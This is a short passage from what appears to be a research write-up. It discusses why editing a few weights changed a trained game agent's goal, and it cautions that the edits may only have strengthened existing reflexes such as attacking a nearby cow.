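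The penalty discouraged changes to many weights, which may partly explain why so few were enough. These weights also came from new training, so they show where a small edit can give the agent a different goal, not necessarily where the original agent's goals were. Because there was no evidence of long-term planning toward a goal, the researcher suspects the edits strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow.
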